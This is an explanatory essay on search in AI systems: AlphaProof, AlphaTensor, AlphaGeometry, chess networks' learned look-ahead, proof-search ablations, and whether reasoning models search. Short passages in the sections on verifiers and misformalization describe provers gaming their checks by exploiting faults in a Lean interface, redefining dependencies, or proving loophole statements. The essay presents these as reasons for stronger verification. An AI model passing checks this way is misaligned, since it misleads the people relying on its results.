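- **People translated the problems into Lean.** A mistranslation in training costs a little wasted effort, but a mistranslation in the competition would have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong theorem, for no points.
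- **Another model proposed the answers.** Four of the six problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The Lean statement of such a problem has a blank where the answer belongs. A participant in Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) quotes the *Nature* paper's explanation that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python code, generated hundreds of candidates. The correct answer was among them for all four problems.
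- **Some solutions took up to three days.** Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved one of its problems within minutes and needed up to three days for the others.

The second kind of help matters less than it may seem, because hundreds of guesses are useful only to a system that can tell which one is right. AlphaProof's training in disproving statements prepared it well for this. For the problem about sums of rounded numbers, a plausible guess is "all integers". The prover can reject it by setting $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$, because $1 + 2 = 3$ is not a multiple of 2. The hard part is proving the correct answer. For one of the four problems, in combinatorics, Gemini proposed the right answer but AlphaProof couldn't prove it.

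The time is harder to dismiss, because three days is eight times as long as the contestants had for all six problems. In Wieser's earlier thread, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked, half in jest, whether a system could claim a silver medal on those terms, since the students would also have solved far more problems with three days for each. But elapsed time is a poor measure for a program that can spread its work over more chips. The result showed that a machine could solve these problems, but not that AlphaProof could do so as efficiently as a talented teenager.

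The failure in combinatorics surprised some people on the forum, because computers are good at counting small cases and simulating games. Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, replied that a simulation can suggest a strategy but doesn't prove that the strategy works unless the simulation covers every strategy the opponent could use. Another participant said that people also find combinatorics problems and their solutions very hard to express in Lean. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested.

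### Strange but valid proofs

AlphaProof's proofs are correct, but parts of them are very odd. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who read them on the day of the announcement, noticed that the solution to the second problem starts with induction on the number 12, written as $(10) + 2$, although there was nothing to prove by induction. AlphaProof solved the entire problem in the base case, which made the induction step trivial. Van Doorn was amazed that it could take such steps and still reach a solution.

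Another participant compared this to AlphaGo, which would play pointless moves in a game it was already winning, because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. The comparison is only partly right if AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic, as Chen and Jiang describe. A pointless step then makes a proof worse, but only by one point, while failing to find any proof is much worse. The search may also find only one proof of a very hard theorem, unnecessary steps included. NanoProof has a routine for removing such redundant tactics.

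The mathematician Kim Morrison took the strange style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from practising against Lean than from reading human proofs. That may well be true of the style, although the system started by imitating steps from mathlib. Not all of its main ideas were strange. Gowers told reporters that AlphaProof sometimes found what he called "a magic key" to a problem, and he was surprised that a program could do this. He added that understanding how it did so would take further research.

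## What a problem must have before it can be searched

AlphaZero's method works for chess, Go and Lean proofs because they share five properties. Many other problems lack at least one of them, and some gain them only after someone finds an unusual way to write the problem down.

### Five conditions

A program can search for a solution to a problem only if its notation can describe every state exactly. AlphaGeometry, the first version of DeepMind's system for Olympiad geometry, had no notation for the path of a moving point. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists such paths among the additions in AlphaGeometry 2. Google DeepMind reports that with these additions, as well as a faster deduction engine and more training data, the system could solve 83% of the past 25 years' Olympiad geometry problems, up from 53%.

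The program must also be able to compute what each step does, or it can't look ahead. A learned model like MuZero's can stand in for the rules, but only as far as its predictions are right.

The problem also needs a *verifier*, a procedure that reliably decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Without one, the search cannot distinguish success from failure. A faulty one is also dangerous, because a search that tries millions of candidates is likely to find the faults, as NanoProof did with its interface to Lean. A prover might also pass Lean's check by redefining something the theorem depends on. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large public collection of research problems in Lean, recommends extra checking programs and human inspection to prevent this.

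Trials have to be quick, because a search can need millions of them. AlphaZero played 44 million games in its chess training. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that chose and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes. If each experiment took a day, running 44 million of them one after another would take about 120,000 years.

Finally, the network needs practice problems of graded difficulty, because it learns nothing from problems it never solves. Self-play supplied them for AlphaZero, and autoformalization for AlphaProof. A search that uses handwritten rules doesn't need these problems, because it doesn't learn.

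### Matrix multiplication as a one-player game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices, $A$ and $B$, gives a third, $C$, whose top-left entry is $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$. The other three entries follow the same pattern, so the obvious method takes eight multiplications.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His method computes $(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})$, uses this product in both $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$, and cancels the unwanted terms with other products. The entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method to the grid and then to the blocks takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64.

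Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the hunt for such methods into a game for AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero:

- **The state** is a three-dimensional table $T$. At the start, the cell $(i,j,k)$ contains 1 if the $i$th entry of $A$ times the $j$th entry of $B$ belongs in the $k$th entry of $C$, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the table has 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1.
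- **A move** is one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of coefficients: $u$ to combine entries of $A$, $v$ to combine entries of $B$, and $w$ to say how much of the product goes into each entry of $C$. The program then subtracts $u_i v_j w_k$ from every cell.
- **The game ends** when every cell is 0. The moves then add up to a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size.
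- **The reward** is −1 per move. If the player runs out of moves, there is a further penalty, based on how many multiplications the leftover table could still need.

Progress in this game is hard to judge by eye. Strassen's product $(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})$, played as the first move, clears two of the eight ones but puts −1 in six empty cells, so the table goes from 8 nonzero cells to 12. Each of Strassen's other six moves also makes the table fuller if played first, so a player who tried to reduce the number of nonzero cells with every move would reject all seven.

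AlphaTensor therefore learns its value estimate, as AlphaZero does. Most of the interesting cases have more than $10^{12}$ possible moves, so it considers only a sample drawn from its network. It also uses an optimistic value instead of the average, because it has no opponent and only needs to find one short game.

Its practice problems come from running the game backward. Fawzi and colleagues chose random moves and added them up to make a table, which is easy, whereas finding the moves that empty a given table is hard. This gave them five million tables with known solutions. Training on these together with the real tables worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tables have different properties from the real ones.

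AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in half a century. However, the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and $1 + 1 = 0$. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the 49, but it cut the number for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

Records like these depend on the exact rules. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method Winograd published in 1968 needs only 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. But it relies on $xy = yx$, which fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaTensor's game excludes this method because no move can add an entry of $A$ to an entry of $B$.

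### What has improved on AlphaTensor

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the best ones, later found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers. Other researchers converted it to use ordinary fractions. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved that no equivalent version uses only whole numbers. AlphaTensor can use only the coefficients its users choose in advance, typically the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it could not have found this method however long it searched. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the $4\times4$ Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists as an unsolved problem whether 47 multiplications are enough for complex numbers.

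In arithmetic modulo 2, 47 multiplications is still the record, but it is now very easy to reach. The program in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) starts from the obvious method, which uses 64 multiplications, and changes it at random. It reaches 47 in about 40 seconds on average on a single graphics processor. AlphaTensor's training took a week on far more hardware, although it covered many matrix sizes at once.

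The faster program has no neural network. It works because Kauers and Moosbauer had found a better set of states and steps, called the *flip graph*. Each state is a complete, correct method, whereas AlphaTensor can run out of moves before emptying the table and end up without a working method. A typical step takes two products that share a factor, say $xy$, which goes into some entries of the answer, and $xz$, which goes into others. It replaces $xz$ with $x(z-y)$ and also adds $xy$ wherever $xz$ used to go, so the answer stays the same. After many such steps, a product sometimes becomes zero, which makes the method one multiplication shorter.

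Efficient methods are harder to find for larger matrices. The best known method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 takes 93 multiplications, and finding it required further restricting the search to symmetric methods. An early flip-graph search beat AlphaTensor's 5×5 record.

Some questions about matrix multiplication don't fit either game. Applied repeatedly to larger and larger matrices, AlphaTensor's 47 gives a method that takes roughly $N^{2.778}$ steps for $N \times N$ matrices. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, written by an internal model, that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI says it has also formalized the result in Lean, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports. Half of that result says that no method can do better. A finished game can't establish this, because it shows only that one method exists.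 A search for a *proof* of the lower bound is possible, but its states and steps are completely different. (For 4×4 matrices, the model's paper gives a lower bound of only 12 multiplications, so Epoch AI's question stays open.)

### Sorting programs and geometry

DeepMind's AlphaDev, from 2023, treats writing short sorting programs as a similar game. The state is the program so far and its effect on the computer's memory for some test inputs. A move adds one machine instruction, and the reward depends on whether the output is in order and how fast the program runs. For sorting three items, AlphaDev found a program with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best version it was compared with. AlphaDev's sorting code was added to a widely used C++ library.

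Checking programs is difficult in general, since no number of tests can cover every input. Short sorting programs are an exception. If a program only compares and moves items, its behavior depends only on their order, and three items have 13 possible orders, counting ties. But the number grows quickly, to 541 for five items and more than 100 million for ten.

AlphaGeometry divides the work differently, between a handwritten deduction engine and a language model. The engine derives every fact it can from the diagram, but many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, one can add the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two identical halves. The engine can't add points, so the language model proposes one and the engine again derives everything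 it can. This cycle repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion.

In the 2024 Olympiad problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point $E$ that made a right angle with two of the triangle's corners, which created the similar triangles the proof needed.

The developers again made practice problems by working backward. They had the engine deduce facts from diagrams with randomly added points, then traced each fact back to the smallest set of steps that proved it. Any point needed for the proof but absent from the statement became an example of a useful construction.

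The language model may not be essential. AlphaGeometry's developers reported that a version with fixed rules for adding points solved only 18 of 30 Olympiad problems. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that reaches gold-medal level with better rules, which try midpoints, reflections, promising intersections and some random points. Geometry already met the conditions for search, so either a language model or rules could guide the search.

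### When the statement is wrong

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* calls a statement with the wrong meaning a *misformalization*, and its contributors have fixed 291 of them. About half misrepresented the original, for example by leaving out an assumption. Another third overlooked one of Lean's conventions. For example, one definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of $x$. The coefficients above the polynomial's highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition.

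Sometimes the error is in the original statement. One problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős is to find whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Both $a$ and $b$ must be larger than a small fixed fraction of $n$, and $a+b$ must exceed $n$ by more than a multiple of $\log n$. As written, the problem is trivial, because setting $b = n$ makes both expressions $a!\,n!$. The source had left out an upper limit on $a+b$ that would rule out this choice when $n$ is large.

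A search is especially likely to find such loopholes, because they are usually much easier than the real problem. The collection's maintainers therefore run AlphaProof on the statements regularly. When it succeeds, a person reads the result and usually finds a misformalization. Even so, an audit of a 100-problem test set found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven were still reasonable problems of similar difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

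Problems that require an answer as well as a proof have another loophole. A program told to find the smallest number with some property could answer "the smallest number with that property" and prove this correct. Lean would accept the proof, so a person or another program has to judge whether the answer is informative.

### Conjectures and definitions

Choosing a good conjecture is harder to set up as a search, because nobody has a verifier that can tell whether a conjecture is good. A statement can be true, like $2 + 2 = 4$, or very hard to settle, without being a good conjecture. For example, it may be very hard to find out whether some extremely distant digit of π is a 7, but few people would care. Mathematicians value a conjecture partly for what it leads to, which can take decades to find out, so trials would also take too long.

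A new definition presents a similar problem. Definitions aren't true or false, and Lean accepts any that are well formed. *Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to test their definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them. Such statements make up more than a third of the collection. These tests can show that a definition captures a familiar concept, but not that a new concept is worth having.

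Attempts to write programs that invent concepts date from the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat wrote AM. He followed it with EURISKO. King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts its designers didn't specify.

The OpenAI proof suggests that this is too pessimistic when there is a definite theorem to prove, because a definition can then be tested by whether it helps to complete the proof. By Maier's account, the proof assigns each table of the kind AlphaTensor works on a "price" that behaves like a distance, and most of its 111 pages build on this picture.

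### Who does the hard part?

One might object that people do the hard part by choosing the states, the steps and the measure of success, and that the machine does only the routine work. King makes this point about prediction programs, for which people supply the problem, the representation, the training data and the definition of success. The flip graph supports the objection, because people devised this better representation, and it let a random walk do in seconds what had taken AlphaTensor a week of training.

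But the history of matrix multiplication also counts against the idea that the representation was the hard part. Mathematicians had known for decades that a multiplication method corresponds to a way of breaking up AlphaTensor's table, and they had worked on the problem in that form by hand and by computer. If the representation had been the hard part, someone should have found a method with fewer than 49 multiplications long before 2022.

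People also don't have to choose a new representation for every problem. Lean took years to build, but it can express problems from most of mathematics, and language models now translate many of them into it. MuZero learned its own representation of each game. But people still had to provide the game and the score, and a language model still has to be given a problem to translate.

Provers have also begun to choose their own intermediate steps. In AlphaProof Nexus, the later system described by Tsoukalas and colleagues, a language model outlines a proof and AlphaProof fills in the gaps. The lemmas in such an outline represent the problem in a way that no person chose. A development version proved 66% of the same 100-problem test set, compared with 49% for AlphaProof alone and 22% for the language model alone, given one attempt and no access to Lean. AlphaProof Nexus has also solved nine of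 Erdős's open problems.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to the choice of question. According to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions during the evaluation that produced the 9/4 result.

Recognizing an important answer may be a separate skill from finding one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that one step of the 9/4 proof also settled a question open since the 1970s, about how hard it is for a circuit to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out.

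## How much of the strength comes from search

Search helps a program like AlphaZero in two ways. During a game, it corrects the network's first estimate of which move is best. During training, it produces the examples that the network learns from, so much of the network's knowledge comes from earlier searches. Researchers can measure the first effect by switching off search in a trained program. The second is harder to measure because it requires training another system without search.

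### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues ran the first kind of test on AlphaGo Zero. They entered its network in a tournament as a separate player that always chose the move with the highest policy probability. The other programs had 5 seconds per move to search.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
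| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Elo ratings predict results. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal players score 50%, a 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change nothing.

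AlphaGo Zero is rated 2,130 Elo points above its own network playing without search. Taken literally, the network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody played enough games to check that, and the figure depends on linking the two players through the programs rated between them. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that Elo assumes players can be compared this way. In rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another, the ratings would be meaningless. But the gap is enormous even if the figure is only a rough estimate.

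The network alone is still a strong player. It is rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran its own search on 176 graphics processors, so it should win about 37% of games against it.

The test probably exaggerates how much AlphaGo Zero needs a deep search, because the network player ignored its own value output. A player can use that output by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best one, which means looking just one move ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared the options in chess:

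| Player | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Value alone | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| Both, with 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 2,858 |

Choosing moves with the value network instead of the policy network closes 31% of the gap between AlphaZero's policy network alone and AlphaZero with search. For Leela, it closes 22%. Search adds more than 400 further rating points in both cases.

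These gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, but that doesn't mean search matters less in chess. For one thing, the searches were shorter. AlphaGo Zero could run about 20,000 simulations in 5 seconds at the speed of its training games, though its final, larger network was presumably slower. The difference between weak and strong play is also larger in some games than in others. In Hex, Jones found that the difference between random and perfect play grows by about 500 points each time the board gains a row and a column.

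### Exchanging training for search

Jones used Hex to measure how well extra training can replace search. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies at many stages of training. Training used searches of 64 nodes per move. For play on the 9×9 board, he then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes.

For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search was down to a single node. If a program needed 450 units of compute per move to reach some rating, it would need about 30 with ten times the training compute and about 2 with a hundred times.

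Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computation than gaining it through training, and was surprised that the two were so easy to exchange. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions it might meet. But a developer trains the network once, while the program searches on every move, so which takes less computation overall depends on how many games the program will play.

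The training itself consisted of games played with search, so the exchange doesn't show that a program can do without it. A longer training run includes more searches, and the network stores some of what they find.

The result also comes from a small game. The best programs play 9×9 Hex perfectly, which leaves no mistakes for search to correct. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gain from search suggests that its network was far from perfect at Go. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are fairly small games too.

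### Grandmaster chess without a search tree

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which took about 24 years of computing time. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

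Without search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (95.6%). Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People and programs rarely play each other there, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. People also tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on, and the network has trouble finishing won games. Several winning moves can get the top score, and because the network has no record of its earlier plans, it may start on one way of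 winning and then switch to another. To fix this, the developers had the player consult Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so it did use some search.

A more serious objection is that all of the training data came from a program that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Ruoss and colleagues describe it similarly, and write that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. In their tournament, their network was 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. Their experiment shows that a network can store much of what searches find, but not that it could have learned this without them.

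Leela's policy network plays about as well as theirs and had no outside teacher. But it learned from Leela's own searches, so the objection applies to it too.

Programs can learn to some extent without search, as one of AlphaGo's policy networks did by playing earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues credit the search inside AlphaGo Zero's training loop with making learning fast and stable, but their paper includes no training run without search for comparison.

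### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that runs without a search tree might still look ahead internally, with each layer of its calculation building on the last. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of weights and found that one with 4 layers solved 40.5% of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%, but going to 32 layers brought no further gain.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a 15-layer Leela network. At every layer, this network has a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine and change what it stores about a particular square.

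They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though White won't move a piece there until the next turn.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that spoiled the solution, such as adding or removing a piece. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one, and let the original run continue. This is called *activation patching*. Patching the destination of White's second move at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination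 of the first move, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

They also found a route this information takes through the network. Parts of the network called *attention heads* pass information between squares, and one of them often passes it from the square where White's second move lands back to the square where the first lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the other 4,095 connections in the same head had a much smaller effect.

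The last experiment used a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read information from the network's activations. It identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. A probe can't show that the network uses this information, but the first two experiments do.

Jenner and colleagues were careful not to call this search, because they had tested only whether the network represents one line of play, not whether it compares several. They had also chosen hard puzzles. Most of these begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that don't.

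*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. The network also represents the player's third move, and there are weak traces of the fourth. Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one line.

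This is closer to search, but it differs from AlphaZero's search in some ways. The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square. Cruz also found no type of puzzle in which a separate square for the opponent's reply had much direct effect on the network's choice, although probes could detect the reply. In minimax, the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

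In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the calculations behind different candidate moves in a newer Leela network. They found that these run largely in parallel, along separate pathways, whereas in a tree search each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones.

The internal look-ahead also came from search, because the network that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned by imitating the searches of an earlier Leela program.

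### Right moves that the network discards

Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%, so without search it would miss the checkmate. A search would correct this almost at once. With the exploration weight of 1.5 from the earlier example, PUCT would try the queen move by the ninth simulation at the latest, then apply the rules and find that the game was over.

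Such mistakes can happen even when the internal look-ahead works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the Leela network would choose if its calculation ended after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. They repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and again found that the network represented the winning line and used it.

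The later layers seem to favor safe moves too strongly in these positions. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network replaces a forcing move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had gotten wrong.

Caution is presumably a good policy in most games, but puzzles are designed to be unusual. The last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points overall, even though it spoils these solutions.

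A very short search would catch most of the errors. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output is higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, the right move received 93% of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the right move. This fits Jones's explanation that search is efficient because the network has to use the same weights for every position, while a search can examine the one on the board.

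### Proof searches that shrink with training

For proofs, Wang and colleagues varied the length of the search in their finished prover, REAP. They gave it 32 separate searches for each of the 244 miniF2F test problems.

| Maximum simulations per search | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 188 | 77.05% |
| 1,024 | 191 | 78.28% |
| 2,048 | 194 | 79.51% |
| 4,096 | 194 | 79.51% |
| 8,192 | 195 | 79.92% |

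Sixteen times as much search solved only seven more problems. But even the smallest budget in the table allows up to 16,384 simulations per problem, spread across 32 searches. Under REAP's schedule for sampling tactics, those searches can together try up to 576 first steps. The table therefore shows that a large search budget works nearly as well as a much larger one, but not how well REAP would do with very little search.

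Removing the value estimates also made little difference. When Wang and colleagues set the network's value to zero for every goal, REAP solved 193 problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one step longer on average. In AlphaGo, by contrast, the value network added more than 400 Elo points. One possible reason is that REAP's value estimate never trains on dead ends.

The search changed much more during training. The next table compares REAP before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate existing proofs, with REAP after four and five stages of reinforcement learning. The first four rows cover the 151 problems that all three versions solved, and the last two cover every search on the 244 problems.

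| | Before | After four stages | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nodes in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Median nodes in the search tree | 901 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean steps in the proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median characters per step | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Median time for Lean to run a step | 12 ms | 15 ms | 43 ms |
| Total time Lean spent running steps | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

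(The paper's main text prints the first figure as "2.368", but the appendix has 2,368.)

After training, the search trees were about a twentieth of their original size and Lean ran 76% fewer steps, but it spent 15% more time on them because each step did more. Wang and colleagues call this "search-interaction compression". A single step now often introduces an intermediate claim, splits it into cases and calls automatic tactics to deal with them. Some of those tactics, such as `aesop`, run small proof searches, so part of the search has moved from REAP's tree into Lean.

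The network has also learned to avoid wasted steps. Wang and colleagues print two proofs that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n whole numbers. The proof from the fourth stage repeatedly rearranges the same expressions for more than 70 lines. The fifth-stage proof takes about 20 lines and follows a much clearer plan, although it also contains some repetition.

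REAP needed search to learn, even though its trees are now often small. All of the proofs it trained on during reinforcement learning came from searches. Before this training, half of the successful searches in the comparison needed trees of 901 nodes or more, and a quarter needed at least 3,891. A prover limited to three nodes would have failed on most of these problems and had no proofs of them to learn from. Three nodes are now often enough because the network learned from proofs that took much longer to find.

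Wang and colleagues didn't train a version of REAP without search, so we don't know how much search contributes. The closest comparison in their results is with Kimina-Prover-RL, a whole-proof model of the same size, which solves 76.6% of the miniF2F problems in 32 attempts, against REAP's 79.9%. Somewhat larger whole-proof models solve up to 86.1%. A prover can therefore become strong without a tree search, though whole-proof models also rely on trial and error across their 32 attempts. Differences in training data and computing make it hard to say what the tree adds.

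## Whether language models that reason in text are searching

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It often tries an approach, finds a mistake and turns to something else. People often call this search, but whether it has much in common with what AlphaZero and AlphaProof do depends on how strictly one uses the word.

### A narrow sense and a wide sense

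In the narrow sense, a program searches if it stores states explicitly, keeps several unfinished options open in a tree, and has a definite rule for choosing which one to extend next. AlphaZero stores chess positions and chooses with PUCT, while AlphaProof stores Lean goals.

In the wide sense, searching means trying something, checking the result and revising. Newell and Simon define a problem as a generator of candidates plus a test for solutions. Their definition is at least this wide, since it covers a student who solves an equation without a wrong step.

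The narrow claim is much easier to test. Anyone with access to the program can count the nodes in its tree, or turn off the tree search and measure how much weaker the program gets, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero. Search in the wide sense can't be turned off separately, because trying and checking are part of the reasoning.

### One long chain of reasoning

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 16 and multiply to 55. It might write that 3 and 13 give 39, which is too small, that 4 and 12 give 48, also too small, and that 5 and 11 give 55. This is search in the broad sense, and a reader could draw the three attempts as branches of a tree.

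The program running the model, though, stores one growing string of text rather than such a tree. When the model "backtracks", it adds a sentence that takes up another idea, and the failed attempt stays in the text. This can help, because the text now records that 39 was too small, which suggests trying numbers closer together. An AlphaZero simulation, by comparison, passes back only a number. But a false assumption near the top of the text may also influence everything after it.

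The model also does its own checking by writing more text. If it miscalculates 4 × 12 as 55, it will stop there with the wrong answer.

A network could still compare options in its internal calculations without showing them in the text, so the text alone can't establish whether it does. Experiments on Leela's chess network found look-ahead of this kind, but only through careful intervention on the network's activations.

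A model can try many options in a long chain of thought and still explore badly. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, repeated combinations it had already tried less often than ordinary language models did, and came close to human performance. But it tried more new combinations that failed than people or OpenAI's o1 did. R1 and o1 are now old, so I don't expect the ranking to hold for current models.

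### Many attempts, with the best one kept

A simpler method is to have the model answer the same question many times and keep the best answer. As with AlphaProof's batches of tactics, more attempts raise the chance that at least one is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, that chance is $1-(1-p)^n$ for $n$ attempts.

A model that makes many attempts at a problem still needs a way to pick out the right answer. For a Lean proof, the kernel can check each attempt. For an answer in ordinary language, a common substitute is to take the most frequent one, but that answer can be wrong. If 5% of the attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, making more attempts increases the chance of choosing the wrong answer.

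This method barely counts as search in either sense. Its tree has a single level, its attempts are checked but never revised, and it needs no rule for choosing branches because no attempt affects any other.

### Repairing a proof from error messages

An *agent*, meaning a language model that can use tools and act on the results, does revise its work when it uses Lean. If it writes the last two lines of the "p and q" proof in the wrong order, it can read Lean's error message, swap the lines and run Lean again.

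This is search in the wide sense, with a much better check than the model's own judgment. It usually isn't search in the narrow sense, because the agent keeps a single draft and revises it. The flip-graph program for matrix multiplication also moves from one candidate to the next without a tree, but its steps come from a short list of permitted changes, while a language model can rewrite any part of the file.

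### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search for text

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to apply AlphaZero's method to ordinary text while developing R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the attempt as a failure. The researchers broke answers into smaller parts that could serve as steps in a search tree, then looked for answers using Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model. They trained both the language model and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and intended to repeat the cycle.

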